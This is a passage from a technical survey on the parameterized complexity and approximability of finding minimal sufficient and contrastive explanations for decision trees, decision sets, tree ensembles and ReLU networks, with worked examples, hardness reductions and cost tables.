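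For n = 1,000 and k = 5, this proof covers 8.25 trillion sets, but one completion can refute many sets at once. If a completion changes only ten of the input's features and receives a different decision, it refutes every set that contains none of those ten, which is about 95% of all sets of five. The hitting-set search described earlier can therefore finish long before it has checked every candidate, though the worst case remains hard.

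### Why contrastive explanations are different

Enumeration can find contrastive explanations for any classifier that runs in polynomial time. Ordyniak and colleagues flip every set of at most k features in turn and run the classifier on each changed input. If the decision changes, the flipped features are a contrastive explanation. The search must include sets smaller than k because flipping another feature can restore the original decision. With 1,000 features, the search takes up to 1,000 runs for k = 1 and 8.29 trillion for k = 5. The method uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works for neural networks as well as decision trees.

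The table compares the two problems when k is the only parameter.

| Model | Sufficient reason with at most k features | Contrastive explanation with at most k features |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | in P | in P |
| Decision tree | XP, W[2]-hard | in P |
| Decision set or list | coNP-hard at k = 0 | XP, W[2]-hard |
| Majority ensemble of trees | coNP-hard at k = 0 | XP, W[1]-hard |
| Multilayer perceptron | coNP-hard at k = 0 | XP, W[2]-hard |

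The difference arises because k limits how many features change in a contrastive explanation, but how many stay fixed in a sufficient reason. A contrastive explanation can be checked with one run of the classifier on the changed input. For a sufficient reason, the classifier must give the same decision on every completion of the fixed features. With 1,000 binary features and k = 5, the other 995 are open, which gives 2^995 completions (roughly 3 × 10^299), and a smaller k gives even more.

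If the number of open features is small instead, sufficient reasons are easy to find by enumeration. For 100 features, there are 161,700 ways to leave three open and eight completions for each, so about 1.3 million runs of any classifier are enough to determine whether an explanation with 97 features exists, though an explanation that long is of little use.

Both problems are hard because it is hard to test whether a classifier is constant, but this difficulty arises at opposite ends of the range of k. The empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the classifier is constant, so finding a sufficient reason is already hard at k = 0. An input has a contrastive explanation of some size exactly when the classifier is not constant, so finding one is hard at k = n, where any number of features may change. For decision sets, it is NP-hard to tell whether an input has any contrastive explanation,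 but checking for one with at most two features takes about n²/2 runs of the classifier.

Not all contrastive explanations are easy to find. A global contrastive explanation is a choice of values that rules out a class for every input with those values. Like a sufficient reason, it must hold for all completions, and finding one is also coNP-hard at k = 0 for decision sets, lists and ensembles.

In a decision tree, both kinds of explanation can be found from the same lists of features. Each leaf of the other class has a list of exactly the features that must change for the input to reach it. A smallest contrastive explanation is therefore a shortest list. A sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from every list, so that no leaf of the other class can be reached. In the example with four sets, the lists for the all-zeros input are the sets themselves. The shortest, {c, d} and {b,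 e}, are easy to see, but finding the hitting set {b, d} requires a search. The bottom-up algorithm from the previous section finds a shortest list in time proportional to the size of the tree.

For decision sets, changing the decision can require finding a hitting set. Suppose the default class is 0 and there is one condition for each of the four sets: a, b and c are all 1; c and d are both 1; a, d and e are all 1; b and e are both 1. The all-ones input meets every condition and is classified as 1. Changing its class to 0 requires breaking all four conditions, and the smallest changes are again {b, d} and {c, e}. The same construction works for every family of sets and leaves k unchanged, so the problem is W[2]-hard. Ordyniak and colleagues proved only W[1]-hardness in the 2024 conference version of their paper and strengthened the result in 2025.

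The opposite change, away from the default class, is easy because the input only has to meet one condition. An algorithm can count the features with the wrong value for each condition and take the smallest count. The difficulty therefore depends on which decision the user wants to reverse. If the default is "approve" and the conditions describe reasons for refusal, a refused applicant faces the hard version, because the changes must remove every reason that applies without introducing a new one. Short conditions make this version easier, since the size of a branching search can then be bounded in terms of k and the length of the conditions.

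It also follows that no polynomial-time method can convert every decision set into an equivalent decision tree, unless P = NP. Otherwise, one could use the resulting tree to find the smallest change that would change the decision. Finding such a change can be much harder for a decision set than for a tree, even though the set may look simpler.

For majority ensembles of trees, Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding a contrastive explanation with at most k features is W[1]-hard, even if no tree tests more than two features. For networks, the vertex-cover proof in the previous section shows NP-hardness but not hardness parameterized by k, because vertex cover is itself FPT. We can show parameterized hardness by replacing the edges of the graph with sets of any size, which turns vertex cover into hitting set. It is easy to build a network that returns 1 exactly when every set contains a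 feature with value 1. At the all-zeros input, the smallest change that reverses this network's decision is a smallest hitting set. The problem is therefore W[2]-hard for networks in general, and it can be even harder for deeper networks.

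## How closely the smallest size can be approximated

If a minimum explanation is too hard to find, a user might accept one that is nearly as small, such as one with eight features when six would be enough. An algorithm has approximation ratio r if its explanation never has more than r times as many features as a minimum one. Returning all n features achieves ratio n whenever the minimum is at least one, so a useful ratio must be far below n. The deletion procedure doesn't guarantee such a ratio, since it can return n−1 features when one is enough.

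### A greedy method for decision trees

In a decision tree, each leaf of the other class gives a list of features, and a sufficient reason must contain a feature from every list. A greedy method repeatedly fixes the feature that appears in the most lists not yet hit. Let k be the smallest number of features that can hit all m lists. In every round, one of these k features appears in at least 1/k of the remaining lists, so at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of them remain afterward. After about k × ln m rounds, this bound falls below one list, so none remain. The greedy method therefore finds a sufficient reason at most about ln m times the smallest size.

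With 1,000 lists and k = 5, the method stops after at most 31 rounds, because 1,000 × 0.8^31 is less than 1. If the tree has 1,000 features, each round reads at most a million list entries, so the run takes about 31 million steps.

The method can miss the minimum even on small examples. In the earlier family {a, b, c}, {c, d}, {a, d, e} and {b, e}, every element appears in exactly two sets. If the method starts with a, the sets {c, d} and {b, e} remain, and they have no element in common. It therefore returns three features, although the two features b and d would be enough.

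No polynomial-time method has a substantially better ratio for trees unless P = NP. This follows from a theorem about set cover, which is hitting set with the roles of sets and elements exchanged. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (Dinur and Steurer, 2014) proves that for every α > 0 it is NP-hard to approximate set cover within (1−α) ln m, where m is the number of elements to cover, which corresponds to the number of sets to hit in hitting set. The reduction from hitting set to decision trees preserves the size of every solution, so an algorithm with a better ratio for trees would achieve the same ratio for hitting set. Ordyniak and colleagues apply the reduction to the exact problem, and the bound on the ratio is a corollary.

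The same corollary applies to contrastive explanations of decision sets and networks, since the constructions in the previous section also preserve size.

### Ratios that depend only on k

A parameterized algorithm is allowed more time than a polynomial-time one, so it might approximate the smallest size more closely. An FPT approximation algorithm runs in time f(k) times a fixed power of the input length and, if an explanation with k features exists, returns one with at most g(k) × k features. Here f and g can be any computable functions of k. The greedy method does not meet this definition because its approximation ratio grows with the size of the tree.

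Karthik, Laekhanukar and Manurangsi (2018), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Approximating Dominating Set*, proved that no FPT algorithm approximates dominating set within a factor of g(k), for any g, unless FPT = W[1]. Dominating set is a special case of hitting set in which each node, together with its neighbours, forms one set to be hit. Both this step and the published reduction from hitting set to decision trees leave k unchanged. As a corollary, under the same assumption, no FPT algorithm can approximate the smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree within a factor of g(k), however fast g grows.

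Shallow trees are an exception. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, so the greedy algorithm's approximation ratio is at most about 0.7d, or about seven for depth 10.

### Relaxed explanations of trees are harder to approximate

A relaxed sufficient reason only has to preserve the decision on a given fraction of the completions. For decision trees, the minimum size of a relaxed sufficient reason is harder to approximate than that of an ordinary one.

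Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish between two cases for a tree with n features and a constant ε > 0, unless satisfiability has a quasi-polynomial algorithm (one that runs in time n to a power of log n). This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. In the first case, some set of at most n^ε features preserves the decision on a fraction 1−ε of completions. In the second, every set that preserves it on a fraction ε has at least n − n^ε features. For n = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, this means distinguishing trees where at most ten features preserve the decision on 75% of completions from trees where preserving it on 25% takes at least 9,990.

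The proof starts from a tree for which it is hard to tell whether some choice of features to fix at 1 makes the output almost always 1, or whether no such choice gives even a small probability of 1. It then adds many fresh features and makes the new tree return 1 if the old tree does or if all the fresh features are 1. The input to explain is all 1s. If a good choice exists among the old features, it is a small explanation. Otherwise, the explanation has to fix nearly all the fresh features. Since j unfixed features are all 1 with probability 2^(−j), it can leave only a few unfixed, at most two for ε = 1/4.

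The stronger assumption comes from the construction of the first tree. Satisfiability is easy for decision trees, so Kozachinskiy reduces from a different problem, in which exactly one variable in each clause must be 1. The initial difference between the two cases is small. To widen it, Kozachinskiy builds the tree from many independent copies of a smaller tree, run one after another, which makes its size quasi-polynomial.

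The theorem cannot hold for exact sufficient reasons of polynomial-size trees. If some set of at most n^ε features were exactly sufficient, the greedy method would find a sufficient set larger by only a logarithmic factor. This size is far below n − n^ε, so the method would distinguish the two cases.

### Networks: from a minimum of zero to a large gap

For neural networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest explanation size within any finite ratio unless P = NP. The smallest size is zero exactly when the network is constant, and any finite multiple of zero is zero. Such an algorithm would therefore return the empty set exactly for the constant networks, but recognizing these is coNP-hard. The same argument applies to decision sets, decision lists and majority ensembles.

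This argument depends entirely on the case where the minimum is zero. The classifier is then constant, so people rarely need an explanation of its decisions. But adding features can turn this case into a large gap between two positive sizes. The following construction adapts a technique from *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022).

1. Take a formula with n variables, written as a list of clauses, and an assignment that makes it false. It is enough to violate one clause.
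2. Replace each variable with the parity of a block of L new features, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.
3. Add one more feature, t. The classifier returns 1 if t = 1 and the formula is false, and 0 otherwise.
4. Explain the input in which t = 1 and the blocks have the parities of the chosen assignment. Its decision is 1.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, {t} is a sufficient reason. If it is satisfiable, a set with fewer than L block features leaves at least one feature unfixed in every block. Each block can then take either parity, so some completion satisfies the formula and changes the decision to 0. Every sufficient reason therefore contains t and at least L block features.

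With 100 variables and blocks of 10,000, the classifier has 1,000,001 features, and the smallest explanation has either 1 feature or at least 10,001. With longer blocks, the gap between these two sizes comes closer to the total number of features N. For every ε > 0, achieving an approximation ratio of N^(1−ε) in polynomial time would therefore let us decide satisfiability in polynomial time. The classifier is a small circuit that we can convert into a network of similar size.

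*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) had already proved a bound of this form for relaxed sufficient reasons. For Boolean circuits with d inputs and any required fraction δ strictly between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest size within a factor of d^(1−α), for any α > 0, unless P = NP. This holds even if the algorithm may return a set that achieves a fraction somewhat smaller than δ.

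The padding replaces each variable of a formula with an AND of several copies, and adds a long AND of fresh features that can also make the output 1. The input again sets every feature to 1. For a formula with 100 variables and δ = 0.9, ten copies of each variable are enough. If the formula is satisfiable, an explanation of at most 1,000 features fixes the copies of the variables that a satisfying assignment sets to 1 and leaves the others open. Each open group of ten is 1 by chance with probability 1/1,024, so all the groups take the right values with probability at least 90%. If the formula is unsatisfiable, only the fresh features can make the output 1. With 1,000,004 of them, any set of a million features leaves at least four open, so the output is 1 with probability at most 1/16.

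The method fails for δ = 1 because an open group can still take the wrong value on some completion, a problem that parities avoid.

In 2026, Bassan and colleagues studied neural networks and tree ensembles when the open features take their values from a fixed dataset. They proved that, unless P = NP, the smallest sufficient or contrastive explanation of a single input cannot be approximated within any bounded ratio, even if the dataset has only one row. Explanations of the whole model are easier to approximate. They define these as sets of features that work well on average over the dataset. If the features are independent, a greedy method approximates the smallest contrastive explanation of this kind within a ratio proportional to the logarithm of the number of rows. For sufficient explanations, the ratio also depends on how much a feature's contribution varies with the features already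 chosen.

### With a perfect solver

The parity construction is hard only because satisfiability is hard. A solver that decides whether the formula is satisfiable also determines the size of the smallest explanation. Since modern solvers often succeed on large formulas, it matters whether approximation is still hard when calls to a solver are assumed to take no time.

Blanc and colleagues prove that the smallest size of an exact sufficient reason for a circuit is hard to approximate. For every ε > 0, telling whether some sufficient reason has at most k features or all have more than k × n^(1−ε) is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

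The proof starts from a problem that is hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1−ε). A circuit has two groups of inputs, x and y, and the task is to set as few x-features as possible to 1 so that the circuit returns 1 for every y. This would be too easy as an explanation problem, because an explanation could also fix some of the y-features. The proof therefore replaces the y-features with the outputs of a function that can still produce every pattern unless many of its inputs are fixed. Block parities have this property, but they add so many features that the factor falls to n^(1/2−ε). A bit-fixing disperser adds fewer features and restores the factor to n^(1−ε).

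Blanc and colleagues also prove that a weaker guarantee is achievable. It depends on K, the size of the minimum sufficient reason for the input where it is largest. If solver calls don't count toward the running time, a randomized algorithm can, with high probability, find a sufficient reason of at most a constant times K^5 features for any input. When K is 5, K^5 is 3,125, so the guarantee is useful only for classifiers with many more features than that. It is an open question whether the bound can be improved to a constant times K.

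The deletion procedure has no comparable guarantee in general. For some classifiers, K is at most proportional to log n, yet some input has a subset-minimal sufficient reason that contains a constant fraction of the features. But if the classifier is monotone, meaning that raising a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the decision from 1 to 0, every subset-minimal sufficient reason has at most K features.

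### Proving a lower bound for one input

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Wäldchen and colleagues stress this and note that people regularly solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. For a single input, one can often prove that an explanation is close to the minimum, even though no algorithm can guarantee this in advance.

The proof uses contrastive explanations. Every sufficient reason must contain a feature from each of them, so if we find j contrastive explanations, no two of which share a feature, the smallest sufficient reason has at least j features. Suppose a classifier has 100 binary features. Flipping each feature separately takes 100 runs and might reveal six that change the decision on their own. Flipping every pair of the other 94 takes 4,371 more runs and might reveal nine pairs that change the decision, no two of which share a feature. The smallest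 sufficient reason then has at least 15 features. If the deletion procedure has returned an explanation with 18 features, it is at most 20% larger than the minimum.

The size of a smallest hitting set for the contrastive explanations found so far is always a lower bound, and it can be higher than the bound from counting disjoint ones. For example, any two of the contrastive explanations {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} share a feature, so counting disjoint sets gives a bound of one, but hitting all three takes two features. The hitting-set search described earlier computes a smallest hitting set in every round, so it provides a lower bound even if it runs out of time.

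If the features are continuous, a verifier has to search for changes that alter the decision, because flipping values is not enough. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2023) uses a verifier this way to compute lower and upper bounds on the size of a network's smallest explanation.

In the parity construction, a single satisfying assignment is enough to prove the large lower bound. To reach that assignment, we have to change the parity of certain blocks, which we can do by flipping the first feature in each, or the second, and so on. This gives L contrastive explanations with no features in common, and {t} is one more. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, some inputs to the circuits in the theorem of Blanc and colleagues have only large sufficient reasons, but no polynomial-length list of contrastive explanations proves that the minimum exceeds k.

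## The number of input features as the parameter

If the features are binary and the classifier runs in polynomial time, an algorithm can find a minimum sufficient reason in time 2^n times a polynomial, where n is the number of features. The problem is therefore FPT when the parameter is n. This holds whether the classifier is a tree, an ensemble or a network, and it includes models whose explanations are hard even to check, for which a small explanation size does not help.

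### Running the classifier on every input

With binary features, every input can be obtained from the given input by flipping a unique set U of features, so the algorithm can keep one mark per set.

1. For each set U, flip the features in U, run the classifier, and mark U if the decision changes.
2. Go through the sets from small to large, and mark U if removing some feature from it leaves a marked set.
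3. Find a largest unmarked set and return the features outside it.

For each input with a different decision, step 1 marks the set of features on which it differs from the given input. A sufficient reason must share a feature with each of these sets. Step 2 uses dynamic programming to decide whether to mark each remaining set by checking slightly smaller sets, instead of comparing it with every set from step 1. After step 2, a set is marked exactly when leaving its features open would allow the decision to change. The features outside a largest unmarked set therefore form a smallest sufficient reason.

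In the three-feature example from the first section, the input was x = 0, y = 0, z = 1. The four inputs that receive the other decision differ from this one on {y}, {z}, {x, z} and {y, z}. Step 2 also marks {x, y} and {x, y, z}. Only the empty set and {x} remain unmarked, so the algorithm leaves x open and returns {y, z}.

The table gives the cost at a million runs per second, with one bit of memory per mark.

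| n | Classifier runs | Time for the runs | Look-ups in step 2 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1 second | 10.5 million | 131 kB |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes | 16 billion | 134 MB |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 13 days | 22 trillion | 137 GB |

The runs are independent, so a thousand processors would finish the 13 days of work in 18 minutes. The runs are also needed only once per classifier, because the stored decisions can be used to explain any other input. At 50 features, though, a single processor would need 36 years.

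The smallest set marked in step 1 is a minimum contrastive explanation. Finding global explanations takes more computation because each feature can be fixed at 0, fixed at 1 or left open. This gives 3^n cases, or about 3.5 billion for n = 20, but the problem is still FPT in n.

### Checking one explanation

Checking a proposed explanation with k features takes 2^(n−k) runs, one for each completion. With 100 features and an explanation that fixes 80, this is about a million runs.

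The deletion procedure can also use exhaustive checks. When it tries to free another feature, it has already checked every completion in which that feature keeps its original value, so it only needs to run the classifier on those in which the feature changes. If the procedure ends with k features, it needs fewer than (k+1) × 2^(n−k) runs. For n = 40 and k = 20, this is at most 22 million runs, or 22 seconds, compared with 13 days for a minimum explanation.

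Checking a short explanation this way takes little computation only if n is small. For example, if a classifier has 30 features, an explanation of five features leaves 25 open.

### Whether a smaller exponent is possible

An algorithm that can only run the classifier needs 2^n runs in the worst case, because any input could be the single exception. An algorithm that reads the classifier's rules might do better, and for decision sets, how likely this is depends on the length of the conditions.

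A decision set with default class 0 returns 1 on every input exactly when a certain formula, with one clause per condition, is unsatisfiable. If no condition tests more than three features, this is the satisfiability problem that takes time exponential in n under the exponential-time hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n) for clauses of any fixed length, so the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review of both claims (The Standard, *Shock, vindication,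 regret*, 2026).

OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) makes no difference at 20 to 40 features. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) assumes OpenAI's proof is correct and works out its constants. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the guaranteed running time stays above 2^n unless the number of variables plus clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

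The earlier picture mostly holds when clauses can be any length. Brunner and colleagues list as open the hypothesis that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves such formulas in time 2^((1−ε)n) times a polynomial in the number of clauses. A weaker limit follows from FPT ≠ W[1] alone: according to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, no algorithm can make the exponent an ever smaller fraction of n at a computable rate. Neural networks can reproduce these formulas without extra inputs, so the same limit applies to explaining the networks.

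### Features with many values

If each feature has V possible values, there are V^n inputs but still only 2^n sets of features. Many inputs can now differ from the given one on the same set of features, so step 1 marks a set if any of these inputs receives a different decision. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

For a text of ten word positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, the marks fit in a table of 1,024 entries. Filling in that table takes 10^50 runs of the classifier, or about 3 × 10^36 years at a million runs per second. Current language models read texts far longer than ten words. Checking a given explanation takes V^(n−k) runs, which at the same speed is a tenth of a second with one position open, just under three hours with two, and 32 years with three.

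Allowing fewer replacement words at each position lowers the base. With the original word and ten alternatives at each position, there are 11^10 inputs, about 26 billion, and checking them all takes seven hours. The resulting explanation guarantees the decision only when the replacements come from those alternatives.

No algorithm can run in time f(n) times a polynomial in V unless FPT = W[1]. Given any graph, let each of n features have the graph's nodes as its possible values, and let the classifier return 1 if the n chosen nodes are all different and adjacent to one another, and 0 otherwise. The empty set explains a decision of 0 exactly when the classifier always returns 0, which means the graph has no clique of n nodes. Testing whether the empty set is an explanation therefore solves the clique problem with the same parameter. The problem is FPT if n and V are both parameters, but if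 n is the only one, it is in XP and as hard as clique.

### Real-valued features and linear regions

An algorithm cannot try all the values of a real-valued feature, because there are infinitely many, but for ReLU networks it only needs to examine finitely many regions. Let d be the number of real-valued features, w the largest number of units in a hidden layer and h the number of hidden layers.

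A unit in the first hidden layer outputs zero on one side of a boundary and its weighted sum on the other. The boundary is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. These boundaries divide the input space into linear regions. Within a region, the same units are active, so the layer's output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A layer of 100 units creates at most 5,051 regions for two features, 166,751 for three, 79 million for five and 1.9 × 10^13 for ten.

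*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer.

1. List the regions that the first hidden layer creates, with the linear function that holds in each.
2. Within each region, work out where the units of the next layer switch on or off. Cut the region along those boundaries and keep the pieces that have full dimension.
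3. Repeat until the last hidden layer.
4. In each final region, use linear programming to find the most extreme output.

Each layer multiplies the number of regions by at most a constant times w^d, so the procedure takes time w^(hd) times a polynomial. With 100 units per layer and three features, adding a second hidden layer raises the upper limit on the number of regions from 166,751 to about 28 billion.

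To check whether a set of k features is a sufficient reason, we search only the inputs that agree with the given input on those features. If we substitute the k fixed values into the first layer, the network has d−k inputs left, and the exponent drops to h(d−k). This corresponds to the 2^(n−k) runs for binary features. There are at most 2^d sets to check, so for a fixed number of layers, finding a minimum sufficient reason is in XP with parameter d.

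### When the output is ever positive

The hardness results of Froese and colleagues concern the simpler question of whether any input makes the network's output positive. The corresponding classifier returns 1 when the output is positive and 0 otherwise. (Negating the output weights and bias, and swapping the classes, gives the convention used earlier, where an output of zero counts towards class 1.) If the output on the all-zeros input is positive, the answer is yes. Otherwise, the decision for that input is 0, and the empty set is a sufficient reason for it exactly when every other input also receives 0, meaning the output is never positive.

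An algorithm for sufficient reasons with k = 0 would therefore decide positivity if its yes and no answers were swapped. Any hardness of positivity parameterized by d carries over to finding small sufficient reasons and to finding contrastive explanations without a size limit. The latter holds because such an explanation exists exactly when the classifier is not constant.

For one hidden layer, the proof turns the multicoloured clique problem into a network with one real input per colour. Each node gets its own whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. With three colours, for example, the nodes could be numbered 1 and 2 for red, 4 and 8 for green, and 13 and 21 for blue. The hidden units form two types of narrow spike, each of height 1:

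- For each colour, the output rises when that colour's input is close to the number of one of its nodes.
- For each pair of colours, it rises when the sum of their two inputs is close to the sum for an edge.

The input (1, 4, 13) selects one node of each colour, which adds 3 to the total. If all three pairs are edges, the sums 5, 14 and 17 add 3 more, for a total of 6. If the edge between 4 and 13 is missing, the total is 5. When the graph contains no such clique, no real input gives more than 5, so an output bias of −5 makes the network positive somewhere exactly when there is a clique. The construction uses three hidden units for each node and each edge, and the number of inputs, d, equals the number of colours. Positivity is therefore W[1]-hard in d. It remains W[1]-hard when the features are limited to a fixed range such as 0 to 1, because one can rescale the node numbers to fit.

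With more hidden layers, the problem becomes hard for higher classes in the series that starts with W[1] and W[2]. The inputs then name which k variables of a formula are true, the first hidden layer translates these names into zeros and ones, and later layers evaluate the formula's alternating levels of AND and OR. Froese and colleagues prove these results for the parameter d:

| Question about the network | One hidden layer | h hidden layers, h ≥ 2 |
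|---|---|---|
| Is the output ever positive? | W[1]-hard, in W[P] | W[h]-hard |
| Does the output take every real value? | W[1]-hard, in W[P] | W[h]-hard |
| Approximate the maximum output within any factor | W[1]-hard | W[h]-hard |
| Is the Lipschitz constant at least L? | W[1]-hard, in W[P] | W[h]-hard |
| Do two different inputs ever give the same output? | FPT | W[h−1]-hard |

The Lipschitz constant is the maximum rate at which the output can change as the input changes. The paper counts the output as a layer, so its two-layer networks have one hidden layer. It also covers the problem of deciding whether one zonotope, a shape formed by adding line segments, fails to lie inside another. This problem is equivalent to positivity for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. It is W[1]-hard in the dimension and belongs to W[P].

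Membership in W[P] limits how hard the problems can be. W[P] contains W[1], W[2] and so on, and lies within XP. A problem is in W[P] if every yes-instance has a proof that an FPT algorithm can check, and the proof has length f(d) times the logarithm of the input length, where d is the number of features and f is some function. For one hidden layer, the proof identifies a region by d+1 corner points, each where d boundaries meet. The checker uses these corners to compute a point inside the region, determines which units are active there and solves one linear programme. With three features and 1,000 hidden units, there may be 167 million regions, but the proof consists of 12 numbers of about ten bits each.

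With parameter d, the problems for one hidden layer are in W[P], so they are not XP-hard unless W[P] equals XP. Membership in W[P] does not make the search faster, and it leaves open where between W[1] and W[P] the problems belong. The paper does not prove membership in W[P] for more hidden layers.

Froese and colleagues also conclude that listing the regions is essentially optimal, since an exponent that grows more slowly than d would contradict the exponential-time hypothesis. Because that hypothesis has reportedly been refuted, the conclusion needs a different basis. For a related problem, Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, assumes the known limit on clique algorithms directly instead of deriving it from the hypothesis. According to Ye, the new satisfiability algorithms do not contradict this assumption.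 A 2026 clique algorithm by Vassilevska Williams and Zamir improves on the exponent kω/3 for large fixed k, but its exponent is still proportional to k.

The network construction keeps d proportional to k and the network's size polynomial, so the same assumption supports an exponent proportional to d. The assumption also supports the earlier limit on global explanations of decision trees, which had relied on the exponential-time hypothesis too.

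### Grouping features

When n is too large, one can combine the features into g groups and fix or free each group as a whole. The computation saved and the drawbacks both depend on what a freed group may contain.

A table column with ten categories often reaches the classifier as ten binary features, exactly one of which is 1. Five such columns give 50 binary features and 1.1 × 10^15 patterns, but only 100,000 of these correspond to possible rows. If the binary features for each column are grouped into one feature with ten values, the algorithm checks only the possible rows, and the explanation loses only guarantees about inputs that cannot occur.

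A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. Grouping them into 16 patches of 7 by 7 pixels reduces the number of sets to check from about 10^236 to 65,536. But if a patch left open can contain any pixel values, each check is as hard as before, since even one patch of black-and-white pixels has about 5.6 × 10^14 possible patterns. Grouping then helps only if a solver can handle the checks.

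The result is still a sufficient reason for the original pixels, though it may include many unnecessary ones. If k pixels are sufficient, so are the patches that contain them, and there are at most k of those. So if the smallest explanation in patches consists of four patches, the smallest in pixels has between 4 and 4 × 49 = 196 pixels.

The checks also take little computation if each group has only two states, such as the original patch or a grey square. The classifier then has 16 binary features, so 65,536 runs are enough. A text of ten sentences, each either kept or deleted, needs only 1,024 runs, however large the vocabulary is.

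A sufficient reason of this kind guarantees much less. Suppose a classifier calls a restaurant review positive if it contains more praise than complaints, and the review consists of one sentence of praise for the food and one neutral sentence about the parking. The sentence of praise is sufficient because deleting the neutral sentence does not change the decision. But replacing the neutral sentence with one that contains two complaints would change it. The explanation also does not identify which words in the sentence of praise matter.

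Contrastive explanations keep more of their meaning. If greying out three patches changes the decision, the altered image is a real counterexample, so the pixels in those patches are also a contrastive explanation under the original definition. This explanation may be far from the smallest, since changing a single pixel might have been enough.

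## Decision trees, decision sets and decision lists

Exhaustive search doesn't depend on how a classifier works, but it becomes infeasible at around 40 binary features. A decision tree or a set of rules can have thousands of features and still be simple in another respect. A tree may have only a few leaves for one of the two classes, and a set of rules may contain few rules or only very short ones. Ordyniak and colleagues use these properties as parameters.

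For a decision tree, the parameter, written L here, is the number of leaves in whichever class has fewer. A tree with 1,000 leaves that refuses a loan at only five of them has L = 5. Decision sets and lists have two parameters, the number m of conditions (which the paper calls terms) and the number a of features in the longest condition. The four-rule list from the first section has m = 4, counting the empty condition at the end, and a = 2. The equivalent tree has two leaves of each class, so L = 2.

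| Model | What stays small | Sufficient reason with at most k features | Contrastive explanation with at most k features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | nothing | NP-hard | in P |
| Decision tree | L | FPT | in P |
| Decision set or list | m | FPT | FPT |
| Decision set or list | a | coNP-hard at a = 3 | NP-hard at a = 3 |
| Decision set or list | a and k | coNP-hard at a = 3, k = 0 | FPT |

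The results for trees stay the same if every path must test the features in the same order. Ordyniak and colleagues find this surprising, because such trees are much more restricted. The results for sets and lists are also the same throughout, although the order of the rules matters only in a list.

### Translating a model into a circuit

The FPT results for L and m follow from a general theorem about Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates with one input gate per feature, AND, OR and NOT gates that combine the feature values, and a single output gate. A decision tree can be converted into such a circuit.

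1. Create an input gate for each feature and a NOT gate that reverses its value.
2. For each leaf of the rarer class, add an AND gate and connect it to the feature values that the leaf's path requires.
3. Connect all the AND gates to one OR gate, which is the output.

The circuit outputs 1 exactly when an input reaches a leaf of the rarer class. One more NOT gate at the end makes the circuit recognise the other class instead.

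In the tree for the running example, class 0 has two leaves, one requiring y = 1 and x = 1 and the other requiring y = 0 and z = 1. The circuit therefore has two AND gates, one connected to y and x and the other to NOT y and z. For the input x = 0, y = 0, z = 1, the second AND gate outputs 1, so the circuit classifies the input as class 0. The circuit for the loan tree needs only five AND gates, one for each of the five refusal leaves, and none for the other 995 leaves.

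A decision list needs extra gates because an earlier rule can override a later one. Ordyniak and colleagues group consecutive rules of the same class and count a group only if no earlier group of the other class applies. The circuit that recognises class 0 in the four-rule list outputs 1 if rule 1 applies, or if rule 3 applies and rule 2 does not. Such a circuit has at most three gates per rule, not counting the input gates, their NOT gates and the output gate.

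### Why few leaves keep the rank-width small

Rank-width measures how simply the parts of a graph connect to one another. Any split of the gates into two groups gives a table with a row for each gate in one group and a column for each gate in the other. An entry is 1 if a wire joins the two gates and 0 otherwise. If the table has rank r, counting modulo 2, it has at most 2^r different rows. The gates in the first group therefore fall into at most 2^r kinds, where gates of the same kind have the same connections to the second group.

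A decomposition places the gates at the ends of a branching tree, so that cutting any branch splits them into two groups. The rank-width is the largest rank among these cuts in the best decomposition. It can be small even for dense graphs. If every node is joined to every other, each cut's table contains only 1s and has rank 1, whereas the treewidth is one less than the number of nodes.

Removing the L AND gates from a tree's circuit leaves each input gate joined to its NOT gate, with no connections between these pairs or to the output. The remaining graph has no cycles, so its treewidth is at most 1. Putting each gate back raises the treewidth by at most 1, so the whole circuit has treewidth at most L + 1. A graph of treewidth t has rank-width at most 3 × 2^(t−1), so the circuit has rank-width at most 3 × 2^L. This bound is 96 for L = 5 and 3,072 for L = 10.

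This bound is enough for the theorem but far from tight. Without the AND gates, we can arrange the remaining pairs so that every cut has rank at most 1. Putting back a gate adds one row or column to each table, which raises its rank by at most 1. The rank-width is therefore at most L + 1, or 6 for five leaves and 11 for ten.

For a list with m rules, Ordyniak and colleagues obtain the bound 3 × 2^(3m), while the row-and-column argument gives 3m + 1. For the four-rule list, these bounds are 12,288 and 13.

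### Writing the explanation as a formula

The next step is to express "S is a sufficient reason" in monadic second-order logic, a language whose variables stand for single gates or sets of gates. A run of the circuit can be described by the set of exactly those gates whose value is 1. The formula combines three statements about such a set A.

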